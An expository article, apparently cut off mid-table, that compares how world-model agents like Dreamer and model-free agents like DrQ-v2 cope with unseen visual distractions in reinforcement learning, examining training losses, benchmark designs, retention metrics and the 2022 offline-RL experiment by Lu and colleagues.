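# Do world-model agents generalise better than model-free agents to unseen visual distractions?

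## Agents, training losses and visual distractions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. In visual reinforcement learning, the agent gets its information from camera images, so it can master a task and then fail when the images change, even though the task is the same. A change in the image that leaves the task the same, such as a change in background, colour, lighting or camera position, is called a visual distraction. An unseen distraction is one that appears at test time but was absent from the training images.

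Researchers disagree about which agents cope best with unseen distractions. A world-model agent learns to predict how its observations or internal states change with its actions, and uses that model to learn or choose actions. A model-free agent maps observations to actions without learning to predict what happens next. One side of the dispute holds that world-model agents generalise better because of what they learn from, so the details of the training losses matter. (A loss is a number that measures an agent's error, and training adjusts the agent's networks to make it smaller.)

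### A walker with a new background

Walker-walk is a standard simulated task in which a two-legged figure moves in a vertical plane and earns reward for staying upright and keeping close to a target speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so a perfect score is 1,000. During training, the figure always walks in front of the same plain backdrop.

In *Dream to Generalize*, Ha, Kim and Kim (2025) trained several agents this way and then replaced the backdrop with natural video, in an easier and a harder version. CURL, a model-free agent, averaged 556 on the easier videos and 58 on the harder ones. The original Dreamer, a world-model agent, scored about 1 on both. Dr. G, a modified Dreamer that Ha, Kim and Kim designed for this test, scored 902 and 782. The walker's body, the physics and the reward rule stay the same, so only the change in the picture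 can explain CURL's drop.

### Learning from recorded actions and from rewards

Nearly all of these agents begin with an encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent state. A second network, the policy, turns the latent state into an action. The agents differ mainly in which errors their encoders are trained to reduce.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest case. Someone supplies recorded pairs of images and actions, and the policy learns to copy the actions. With $f$ for the encoder, $\pi$ for the policy and $D$ for the recorded data, the loss is the average squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one:

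$$L_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\big[\lVert \pi(f(x)) - a \rVert^2\big]$$

If the recording has a knee torque of 0.6 and the policy outputs 0.4, that joint adds the squared difference, 0.04, to the loss. The loss doesn't use rewards. It trains both the policy and the encoder, so the encoder keeps information that helps reproduce the recorded action.

Actor-critic methods learn from rewards by training two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much future reward will follow from an action. DrQ-v2, the usual model-free baseline, is an actor-critic method that Yarats, Fergus and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021). *V-Simba* (2026) still calls DrQ-v2 the de facto architecture for many recent visual agents.

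DrQ-v2 takes three consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, stacked so that the encoder can pick up speed as well as position. It then pads the edges and crops the result at random, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in any direction. This is an augmentation: an alteration of the training images that teaches the agent to ignore that alteration. The encoder turns the shifted frames into a latent state $h_t$, and the critic $Q$ learns from the temporal-difference loss:

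$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(h_t,a_t) - y)^2\big], \qquad y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \min\big(\bar{Q}_1(h_{t+n},a_{t+n}),\, \bar{Q}_2(h_{t+n},a_{t+n})\big)$$

The target $y$ is the sum of the reward $r$ that the agent collected over the next $n$ steps and the critic's estimate of the reward after that. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. DrQ-v2 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate reward. It computes the target with slowly changing copies of the critics (marked by the bar over $Q$) to keep the target steady.

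Suppose the walker receives rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 over three steps, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the lower critic estimate for the situation it reaches is 60. The target is 0.8 + 0.891 + 0.882 + 0.970 × 60, or about 60.8. If a critic predicted 55, its error is 5.8, and training raises the prediction.

The actor's loss is the negative of the critic's estimate, so training shifts its actions toward those the critic rates highly. Yarats and colleagues do not let this loss change the encoder. As a result, only the critic's error in predicting reward shapes what DrQ-v2 extracts from an image.

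A hybrid of the two approaches matters for the 2022 experiment behind the claim about world models. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and never try anything out during training. Under those conditions a critic easily overrates actions that the recordings do not contain. Their model-free agent, DrQ+BC, adds a copying penalty to the actor's objective to hold it near the recorded behaviour:

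$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\, Q(h,\pi(h)) - (\pi(h)-a)^2\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ rescales the critic's estimate so that neither term dominates the other. The copying penalty updates only the actor, so the encoder of DrQ+BC still learns from the temporal-difference loss alone. In pure behaviour cloning, the encoder learns from the actions.

### How Dreamer learns

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced Dreamer, the best-known family of world-model agents that learn from images, in *Dream to Control*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the line from PlaNet, a predecessor that used its model to plan each move, to a fourth version of Dreamer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* and ran it on more than 150 tasks with one configuration. DreamerV3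 remains a standard reference point, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats it as representative of the whole approach.

The core of Dreamer is a recurrent state-space model, a network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. Each training step in DreamerV3 runs as follows.

1. The sequence model updates the memory from the previous step's memory, latent variables and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
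2. The dynamics predictor forecasts the new latent variables from the memory alone, before the new image comes in: $p(z_t \mid h_t)$.
3. The encoder takes in the new image $x_t$ and produces the latent variables with its help: $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ make up the latent state.
4. From the latent state, a decoder redraws the image and a reward predictor estimates the reward. (A further small network predicts whether the episode continues.)

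Training pushes the following objective up:

$$J = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(x_t \mid h_t,z_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid h_t,z_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards image reconstruction. It is high when the decoder gives the real image a high probability, and with the usual choice of distribution it amounts to the squared difference between real and redrawn pixels, with a minus sign. That difference is the reconstruction loss. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and the decoder has to get all of them roughly right. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains it, pixel reconstruction forces all the information about the observation through the model's hidden state. That includes the background. (*MuDreamer* itself proposes a decoder-free world model, one that trains without redrawing pixels.)

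The second term does the same for the reward, which is one number per step.

The third term involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when they match. Here it compares what the encoder infers from the image with what the dynamics predictor forecast without it. Subtracting the divergence trains the predictor to match the encoder's output in advance, which is how the model learns the effects of actions. It also penalises the encoder for keeping unpredictable details.

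The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the KL term simplifies the representation, and the right value depends on the images. Hafner and colleagues note in the DreamerV3 paper that complex 3D scenes need a large $\beta$ because they contain detail irrelevant to control, while games with static backgrounds need a small one because a single pixel may matter. DreamerV3 handles this by splitting the KL term in two. The part that trains the predictor has a weight of 1, and the part that simplifies the encoder's output has a weight of 0.1. Both switch off once the divergence falls below a small threshold.

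The actor and critic then learn inside the model. Dreamer takes latent states from stored experience and rolls each one forward without any images. At each step, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward predictor scores it. The rollout covers a short horizon, which is 16 steps in DreamerV3. The critic estimates the reward beyond the horizon, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to high total reward. In the 2019 version, Hafner and colleagues hold the world model fixed during this stage, so the actor and critic use the latent representation without changing it.

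| Agent | What trains the encoder | What trains the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | Error in copying recorded actions | The same error |
| DrQ-v2 | Critic's temporal-difference error | Critic's estimates |
| DrQ+BC | Critic's temporal-difference error | Critic's estimates and copying error |
| Dreamer (2019) | Image reconstruction, reward prediction, KL term | Predicted rewards and values in imagined trajectories |

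World-model and model-free agents perform about equally well on clean images. Yarats and colleagues found that DrQ-v2, a model-free agent, matched DreamerV2, a world-model agent, on the DeepMind Control tasks and trained about four times faster. Any difference under distraction therefore does not reflect which agent is better at the task itself.

### How Dreamer acts

Dreamer does not use many of these components when it acts. The encoder combines each new frame with the memory to produce the latent state, and the actor chooses an action from that state. DreamerV3 does not plan ahead or reconstruct the image before acting. The decoder provides a training signal, and Lu and colleagues describe it as effectively discarded at deployment. If reconstruction helps against distractions, it must therefore do so through its effect on the encoder during training.

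Each new frame also corrects the latent state. If the model predicted that the walker's left foot would have landed, but the frame shows it still in the air, the encoder can revise the latent variables to fit the frame. A bad forecast therefore need not grow worse over the episode. However, distractions such as a strange background also reach the encoder at every step, and the memory carries some of their effect forward to the next.

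### The simulated benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with a shared scoring scale. Besides walker-walk, the usual tasks are making a flat two-legged "cheetah" run, swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with a two-joint arm and keeping the walker upright. In the suite, the viewpoint, lighting and background stay constant, so everything that moves in the image is relevant to the task.

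*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds visual distractions to these tasks without changing the physics. It changes object colours, moves the camera and plays real videos in the background, each at an adjustable strength. A distraction can stay fixed for an episode or change from frame to frame.

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a broader protocol, covering locomotion, table-top manipulation, driving, indoor navigation and dexterous hands. An agent trains in one fixed scene and is then tested zero-shot, with no further training or adaptation, in changed scenes. The changes to appearance, lighting and camera view are visual distractions. RL-ViGen also tests new scene layouts and new robot bodies, but these alter what actions do, so those results concern a different problem. All eight algorithms in the original study are model-free, so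 it does not show how world-model agents compare. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) applies the same protocol to both world-model and model-free agents, with seven types of distraction on the DeepMind Control tasks and a set of altered scenes in Robosuite, a simulator of robot arms.

### Three kinds of test

Papers use "robust to distractions" for the results of three quite different experiments. Stone and colleagues ran all three, on model-free agents.

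A seen-distraction test scores an agent on the same distractions that were present throughout its training. It measures whether the agent can learn at all with distractions present. Stone and colleagues trained agents with up to 60 background videos and tested them on those same videos. Scores fell as the number of videos grew.

In a new-distraction test, an agent is trained on some distractions and tested on others. It can learn during training that backgrounds vary and do not affect reward, and the test measures how well that learning generalises to new distractions. The same agents were also tested on 30 videos they had not seen in training. Their scores rose as the number of training videos grew, then levelled off.

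In a clean-trained test, the agent trains only on undistorted images. Stone and colleagues took agents trained on the plain suite and added distractions afterwards. The best methods tolerated colour changes fairly well, losing half their score at a strength of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They lost half at 0.2 for camera changes and below 0.1 for backgrounds, where the video is only faintly blended into the original backdrop. This kind of test is the hardest to pass because nothing in the training images indicates that the background is irrelevant. The background never changed, so training did not penalise an encoder for responding to it.

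The new-distraction and clean-trained tests both count as zero-shot, which causes much of the confusion. Park and colleagues separate them, pointing out that many world-model agents advertised as distraction-proof rely on exposure to distractions during training or on adaptation at test time. Augmentation makes the distinction less clear, because an agent whose training images were blended with other photographs has not trained on purely clean images, even if the simulator produced only clean ones.

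Lu and colleagues combine the tests in one experiment. They vary the share of distracted images in the training data from 0% to 100% and score each agent on the original images, on the training distraction and on an unseen one. At 0%, both distractions are new to the agent, so the scores on them are clean-trained test results. At 25% or more, the score on the unseen distraction is a new-distraction test result. At 100%, the agent has not seen the original plain background during training either.

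### Retention and how it misleads

Agents' scores differ even without distractions, so researchers often compare agents by retention, which is an agent's score with distractions divided by its score without them. An agent whose score falls from 800 to 400 retains 50%. Lu and colleagues plot their distraction results this way.

One weakness of the ratio is that failing agents rarely score zero. On walker-walk, random actions earn an average of 42.3 points out of 1,000 in Lu and colleagues' data. The table below uses invented agents to show how this affects the ratio. Its last column subtracts 42.3 from both scores before dividing.

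| Walker-walk agent | Clean score | Distracted score | Retention | Retention above random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong agent | 800 | 400 | 50% | 47% |
| Weak agent | 100 | 60 | 60% | 31% |
| Strong agent, reduced to random actions | 800 | 42.3 | 5% | 0% |
| Weak agent, reduced to random actions | 100 | 42.3 | 42% | 0% |

The weak agent has higher plain retention than the strong one, 60% to 50%, although it barely walks in either condition. The measure is more misleading in the bottom two rows, where both agents have lost everything they learned but appear to keep 5% and 42% of their ability. The size of the distortion also depends on the task. Random actions earn only 6.6 points on the cheetah task, so an agent that fell from 100 points to that level would appear to keep 7%.

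Something similar happens in real data. Without distractions, Stone and colleagues report an average score of 265 for SAC, a basic actor-critic method, and 836 for SAC with random cropping. Under their medium setting with moving distractions, the two score 86 and 89. Plain SAC therefore keeps 32% of its score and the cropping version 11%, which makes plain SAC look three times as robust even though the two score about the same with distractions. Separate agents were trained in each condition, so these ratios describe the methods rather than single trained agents, but the arithmetic is the same. Ratios could mislead in the same way on Robosuite, where Park and colleagues report that many of their baselines fall to near-random scores.

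Subtracting the random score helps but is not always enough. Stone and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, whose camera was turned backwards so that they saw nothing relevant to the task. In the medium setting with moving distractions, the agents that could see the task barely outscored the blind ones.

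## The argument that reconstruction makes an agent robust

Lu and colleagues compared DrQ+BC with Offline DV2, a version of Dreamer adapted to fixed recordings, and found that Offline DV2 kept more of its score when the distractions were new. They attribute this to the world model's self-supervised loss, which takes its targets from the images.

1. Rewards and action labels carry little information about an image. A policy trained on them can therefore succeed in training by using an accidental cue, such as a background that happens to change along with the right action.
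2. Image reconstruction forces the latent state to carry the body's pose, because the decoder cannot redraw the limbs in the right place without it.
3. The actor learns from latent states alone, and its errors do not change the encoder.
4. So if the encoder still places an image with a new background near the latent state for the right pose, the actor chooses nearly the same action and the behaviour survives.

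The third premise holds by construction. Offline DV2 trains its world model for 800 epochs before training the actor and critic, so their training cannot affect the encoder. The "if" in the last step is the weak point, because a reconstruction loss constrains the latent state only on training images. It can make the encoder preserve a walker's pose against the usual backdrop, but it does not determine how the encoder responds to a new backdrop.

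### Accidental cues

In walker-walk, a recorded action is six numbers and a reward is one, while an image contains thousands. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* that an encoder may learn very little from reward alone. They trained SAC, the basic actor-critic method, on images and, separately, on the body's true joint positions and velocities. On walker-walk, the agent trained on images scored 33, about what random actions earn, while the agent trained on positions and velocities scored 974. The reward signal is sometimes strong enough, though, since DrQ-v2 matches a world-model agent on clean images without reconstruction.

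An agent can also do well in training by relying on visual features that merely correlate with reward. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained model-free agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 others. The game rewards horizontal progress. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a policy, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, clouds and background textures, all of which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000.

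Song and colleagues then blacked out the scoreboard during training. Average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard did some harm, but removing it closed only a small part of the gap between training and test reward.

Cloned policies have the same weakness. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that copies the driver can predict braking from the light and never learn to detect pedestrians. To test the idea, they printed the previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted the expert's held-out actions more accurately but earned less reward. They also cite a driving experiment in which adding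 a record of the car's past positions improved predictions but raised the collision figure from 3.38 to 6.49. *BPP* (2026) still reports that adding past observations often hurts cloned robot policies.

These results support the first premise but count against the argument as a whole. In each of de Haan and colleagues' comparisons, the policy with more information did worse. A reconstruction loss adds information to the latent state, including information about the background, and the actor may use the wrong part of it.

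Background cues also affect real robots. In a task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot pulls a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. The training data contain both movements equally often, but each movement appears more often with one background colour. The recordings that caused failures were horizontal pulls against a white background, and rebalancing the data to correct for them brought the success rate to 84%.

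*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the cues that robot policies may rely on. Robotics research on this problem is recent, according to *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026).

### Whether the latent state holds the pose

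The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from a probe by Yarats and colleagues. They trained SAC on the cheetah task with and without an added reconstruction loss, then froze both encoders and fitted a linear map from each encoder's output to the body's true positions and velocities. The map recovered these values easily from the encoder trained with reconstruction and much less well from the one trained without it.

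The probe used only clean images, so it does not show what happens when the background changes. The two agents also differed in skill. Plain SAC scored 366 on this task, while an agent given the true body state scored 836, so plain SAC's encoder may have captured less information about the pose simply because the agent had learned less.

Both agents in this comparison are model-free. The added loss reconstructs the current frame and does not predict the next one. If the second premise is right, the robustness comes from the reconstruction loss, which a model-free agent can use too. For instance, *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model-free agent to predict the next image, with the aim of learning from less data.

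Reconstruction can also lose small objects, because a pixel loss weights each part of the picture by its area. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, found this problem in a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and decoder trained with a reconstruction term and a KL term much like Dreamer's. When they gave the KL term a large weight, objects in a 3D game disappeared from the reconstructions, and they had to replace the pixel loss with one that compares higher-level features. The walker's body takes up more of the image, so reconstruction is more likely to preserve its pose than a distant object, but the premise is less secure for tasks that depend on something small.

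### Decoding unfamiliar scenes

In Appendix D.5, Lu and colleagues tested whether the pose is preserved when the scene changes. They ran Offline DV2 in scenes with an unfamiliar distraction and decoded its latent states back into images. The first models they examined had been trained on one fixed distraction and were tested on a different one, the setting where Offline DV2 transferred best.

The decoded pictures show the background and colours from training, whatever is in front of the camera, but in many cases the walker has the same pose as the real one. Lu and colleagues infer that the decoder has overfitted to the surroundings while the latent state still captures the joint positions and angles, and they say this explains the strong transfer.

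A model trained on a mixture of two distractions did worse. When it was tested on a third, its latent states split between the two it was trained on. Partway through the episode, the decoded picture switched from one robot colour and background to the other, and the pose became confused. Lu and colleagues think this probably explains why agents trained on mixtures often transferred worse than agents trained on a single distraction. This model was also trained with a reconstruction loss, so such a loss does not reliably protect the pose.

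The decoded pictures are suggestive examples, but Lu and colleagues do not count how often the decoder recovered the pose, and "in many cases" could mean most or a third. A count would also need a baseline, because the model's training data came from random actions and, by their description, consist mostly of failed states. A decoder that produced a typical fallen walker regardless of the new image might therefore match the real pose fairly often.

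Dreamer's decoder also uses the model's memory, so some of the recovered pose may come from the model's prediction of how the body moves rather than from what the encoder extracts from the unfamiliar image.

The most important omission is that Lu and colleagues did not probe DrQ+BC's encoder for the pose. If the pose were as easy to recover from that encoder as from Offline DV2's, reconstruction could not explain why Offline DV2 transferred better. DrQ+BC's weaker transfer would instead come from how its policy uses the encoder's features.

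### A two-number image

A small example can test whether "the policy ignores the background" follows from "the loss needs the pose". Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a pose $p$ and a background $b$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct action is $p$. In training, $b$ always equals $p$, much as the scenery in Sonic moves whenever the character does.

A cloned linear policy outputs $w_p p + w_b b$. Because $b = p$ in the training data, the policy fits perfectly whenever the two weights add up to 1, so there are infinitely many solutions. *CIVIL* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest weights, as Song and colleagues explain for linear regression. Here both weights are one half, so the policy outputs $(p+b)/2$.

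We can now train an encoder to compress the image into one number from which a decoder can reconstruct both $p$ and $b$. The standard linear solution, the first principal component, is $z = (p+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The decoder reconstructs each number as $z/\sqrt{2}$, which is exact on the training data. A policy trained on $z$ learns to output $z/\sqrt{2}$, which is again $(p+b)/2$.

At test time, let $b$ vary independently of $p$. Both policies then have the same squared error:

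$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p - \tfrac{p+b}{2}\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p-b)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{4}(1+1) = 0.5$$

A policy that ignored the image and always output 0 would have an error of 1, so each policy has lost half the benefit of using the image. A policy that used $p$ alone would have no error and would also fit the training data perfectly, but neither loss is lower for it than for the mixture.

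Song and colleagues analyse a larger version of this problem for a policy trained on a control cost. Their observations contain 100 numbers that mean the same thing in every level and 1,000 that depend on the level. With a single training level, any mixture of the two sets gives an optimal policy. For a one-step version of the task, they prove that gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific part. The gap between training and test grew roughly as the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

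Unlike in this example, the background is constant during training when agents are trained on clean scenes. If $b$ is always 0 in training, the weight on $b$ has no effect on the output, so training leaves it at its starting value. A policy that started with a weight of 0.3 on $b$ and learned the correct weight on $p$ would have an error of 0.09 once $b$ began to vary with variance 1. Training with reconstruction also leaves the encoder's weight on $b$ unchanged, because the decoder can redraw a constant background without information from the latent state. Penalising large weights would reduce the error under either loss.

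The argument is stronger if the image contains the pose twice. Suppose that two cues, such as the positions of a robot's hand and forearm, both equal $p$ in training, and that the task-trained policy uses only the first cue while the reconstruction averages the two. Noise of variance 1 on the first cue then gives the task-trained policy a mean squared error of 1. A policy that acts on the reconstruction passes on only half of the noise, so its mean squared error is 0.25.

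| Change at test time | Task-trained policy | Policy on the reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background becomes independent of pose | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise on the cue the task-trained policy uses | 1 | 0.25 |
| Noise on the other cue | 0 | 0.25 |
| Independent noise on both cues | 1 | 0.5 |

If the noise is equally likely to hit either cue, the average errors are 0.5 and 0.25, so the reconstruction still has the lower error. This advantage assumes that training on the task loss produces a policy that uses only one cue. The linear policy from the first example would have split its weight between the two cues and done just as well.

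The assumption is plausible because neural networks tend to learn the easiest cue first. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a policy relies on an irrelevant feature, such as background texture, when that feature is easier to learn than the object's pose, even if the pose predicts the action better.

Reconstruction therefore preserves information about the pose, sometimes in a form that tolerates damage to one part of the image. But the decoder also has to redraw the background, so reconstruction does not guarantee that the encoder ignores it.

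### Correlated factors in trained autoencoders

Trained networks mix correlated features in a similar way. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models, all variants of the VAE, on images in which they had made two properties correlate. In one set of simple rendered scenes, larger objects appeared at larger viewing angles. When the correlation was strong, the models typically stored both properties across the same two latent numbers. One followed size and angle as they rose together, and the other followed small departures from that pattern.

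Träuble and colleagues measured the mixing with an entanglement score, which is higher when two properties are harder to separate. Size and angle scored 0.38 under the strongest correlation and 0.08 without any correlation. The median for the other pairs of properties was 0.09 under the strongest correlation. The paper also proves that a model that assumes independent latent variables can match correlated data perfectly only by mixing the properties. The proof doesn't cover Dreamer, because Dreamer's expected latent variables depend on its memory, but the experiments used the same kind of loss as Dreamer.

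One result supports the argument about reconstruction. Träuble and colleagues tested a model with strongly mixed latents on large objects at small angles, a combination that never occurred in training. The model redrew the objects correctly, so its latents had kept the information despite the change, much as the walker's pose often survived in Lu and colleagues' pictures.

A policy would still have to learn to use that information. In terms of the two-number example, the model stores something like $p+b$ and $p-b$, and recovering $p$ takes both. During training $p-b$ barely varies, so a policy gains little by learning to use it. Separating the two properties required outside information, in this case 100 labelled examples, which reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17.

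### Learning to see before learning to act

Higgins and colleagues set out most of the argument in 2017, before Dreamer existed. They imagine an agent that earns reward for picking up oranges, which are always in blue rooms, and for avoiding apples, which are always in red ones. Reward alone may teach the agent to treat "orange in a blue room" as a single thing, and it then fails when the rooms are swapped. They built their own agent, DARLA, by training a VAE on unlabelled images, freezing the encoder, and training a model-free policy on the latent states alone. DARLA therefore has a reconstruction loss but no model of what happens next.

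DARLA was tested in a 3D game, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others in rooms of a different colour, and on a robot arm reaching for an object. The arm tests included new object colours and camera positions in simulation, and a transfer to a real arm. Across tasks and learning algorithms, DARLA's score in the new setting was a median of 2.7 times that of the standard agents.

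Higgins and colleagues also compared three encoders, keeping the images and the rest of the procedure the same. The first came from a VAE with a large KL weight, which tends to store separate properties in separate latent numbers. The second came from a VAE with a small KL weight, which mixed the properties together. The third came from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore corrupted images. All three learned by reconstruction, but the first transferred significantly better than the other two.

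DARLA also kept the least information, using 8 of its 32 latent numbers on the arm task while the other two used all 32. In the game, agents whose encoders separated the properties more cleanly scored higher after the change, with a correlation of 0.6. Keeping the object separate from its surroundings helped DARLA, and reconstruction alone did not achieve that separation.

The choice of images also helped. For the game, Higgins and colleagues trained the VAE on images of every object in every room. For the arm, they had it reach for imaginary objects in random places, so that its position did not reveal the object's position. In effect, they removed the condition $b = p$ from the training data. In the game, the encoder had therefore already been trained on the combinations that were new to the policy.

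The DARLA paper reports mixed results on freezing the encoder. Letting reward signals adjust the encoder during policy training made transfer much worse with A3C, an actor-critic method, but an agent based on DQN, which learns action values from stored experience, still did very well. UNREAL, an agent that adds several unsupervised tasks to A3C, transferred worse than plain A3C in the game.

A later study tested agents on images that were new only to the policy and on images that were also new to the encoder. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 VAEs on images of a robot finger and a cube, which appeared in eight different colours. They froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies to reach or push the cube, using only four of the colours. They then tested the policies on the other four colours,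 on colours the encoder had never seen, on a sphere in place of the cube and on a real robot. Many of the agents were surprisingly robust, even on the real robot.

This supports the last step of the argument better than the decoded pictures do, but it has two limits. The policies received the finger's joint angles directly, so only the cube's state had to come from the image. Every encoder also learned by reconstruction, so the study does not show how an encoder trained on reward would have performed.

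Träuble and colleagues offer a way to measure what Lu and colleagues judged by eye. They trained a small network to predict the true properties of the scene, such as the cube's position, from the latent state, and then measured its error on images with unfamiliar colours or shapes. That error reliably predicted how well the agents generalised. The method needs no decoder, so researchers could apply it to the encoders of both Offline DV2 and DrQ+BC.

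## The 2022 experiment behind the claim

Lu and colleagues compared Offline DV2 with DrQ+BC as part of V-D4RL, a benchmark they built for agents that learn from recorded images. It covers walker-walk, cheetah-run and a humanoid task on which every agent they tried did badly. Each task has five kinds of recording. Random recordings show random actions. Medium recordings come from a policy that has just learned to score above 500 out of 1,000, and expert recordings come from a fully trained one. Mixed recordings were collected while the medium policy was training to reach that level, and medium-expert recordings combine the medium and expert sets.

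The medium and expert policies took the body's true positions and velocities as input, not images. Lu and colleagues rendered the images afterwards, so they could add visual distractions without changing the recorded behaviour.

### The two agents

Offline DV2 is DreamerV2 with a penalty for uncertainty. A learned model, like a critic, can overrate actions that the recordings do not contain. Offline DV2 therefore has seven dynamics predictors instead of one, and subtracts their disagreement from the predicted reward:

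$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{7} \big(\mu^k(s,a) - \mu^*(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu^k$ is the output of predictor $k$ and $\mu^*$ is the average of all seven. If six predictors give 0.5 for a single output number and the seventh gives 1.2, the average is 0.6 and the squared differences add up to 0.42. With $\lambda = 3$, the value for random recordings, the reward falls by 1.26. The penalty is zero when the predictors agree, so the actor learns to stay in situations where training on the recordings has made them agree.

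The penalty affects only the actor's training. The trained agent does not use it when it processes an image, so the penalty does not directly protect against an unfamiliar background.

DrQ+BC adds a copying penalty to the actor's objective, as described earlier. The remaining detail is the weight on the critic's estimate:

$$\lambda = \frac{2.5}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |Q(h_i,a_i)|}$$

If the critic's estimates in a training batch average 50, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the scaled estimates average 2.5. The balance between earning reward and copying the recordings therefore stays about the same however large or small the rewards are. Lu and colleagues tried values other than 2.5 and saw no noticeable benefit.

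### Scores after clean training

The distractions came from the suite by Stone and colleagues, at low, moderate and high severity. At each severity, distracted images made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. The unseen test distraction had the same severity as the one in training. Each score is the average of six training runs with different random seeds, divided by ten from the usual score to give a scale from 0 to 100.

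The table shows how the 0% agents, which trained only on plain images, scored on the unseen distraction. It also gives their plain retention and their retention above random. The random scores are 4.2 for walker-walk and 0.7 for cheetah-run.

| Severity | Offline DV2, walker-walk | Retention | Above random | DrQ+BC, cheetah-run | Retention | Above random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
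| No distraction | 28.7 | 100% | 100% | 79.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Low | 20.0 | 70% | 64% | 1.1 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 15.1 | 53% | 44% | 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| High | 10.7 | 37% | 27% | 0.5 | 0.6% | −0.3% |

At low severity, for instance, Offline DV2 keeps 15.8 (20.0 − 4.2) of the 24.5 points (28.7 − 4.2) it had gained over random actions. Subtracting the random-action score lowers its retention by 5 to 11 percentage points but barely narrows the gap between the agents. DrQ+BC does no better than random actions at any severity.

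The distraction used in the mixtures was also new to these agents. On it, Offline DV2 scored 25.9, 21.0 and 14.1 at the three severities, and DrQ+BC scored 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the gap is not specific to one test scene. At low severity, Offline DV2 kept 89% of its above-random score on this distraction but 64% on the other, so retention depends on the distraction as well as the agent.

### Training with distractions

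In the next table, "seen" is the distraction in the training data and "unseen" is the new one.

| Severity, distracted share | Offline DV2: plain | Seen | Unseen | DrQ+BC: plain | Seen | Unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, 25% | 28.1 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 73.9 | 77.5 | 8.7 |
| Low, 50% | 22.5 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 72.3 | 82.2 | 8.5 |
| Low, 75% | 16.3 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 67.6 | 85.5 | 7.6 |
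| Low, 100% | 29.4 | 29.7 | 18.6 | 4.2 | 86.6 | 4.5 |
| Moderate, 25% | 28.6 | 19.1 | 14.9 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 3.1 |
| Moderate, 50% | 19.8 | 20.5 | 11.2 | 68.0 | 83.6 | 3.4 |
| Moderate, 75% | 24.4 | 20.0 | 11.9 | 55.4 | 86.1 | 3.7 |
| Moderate, 100% | 20.1 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 0.9 | 86.7 | 2.0 |
| High, 25% | 24.6 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 1.3 |
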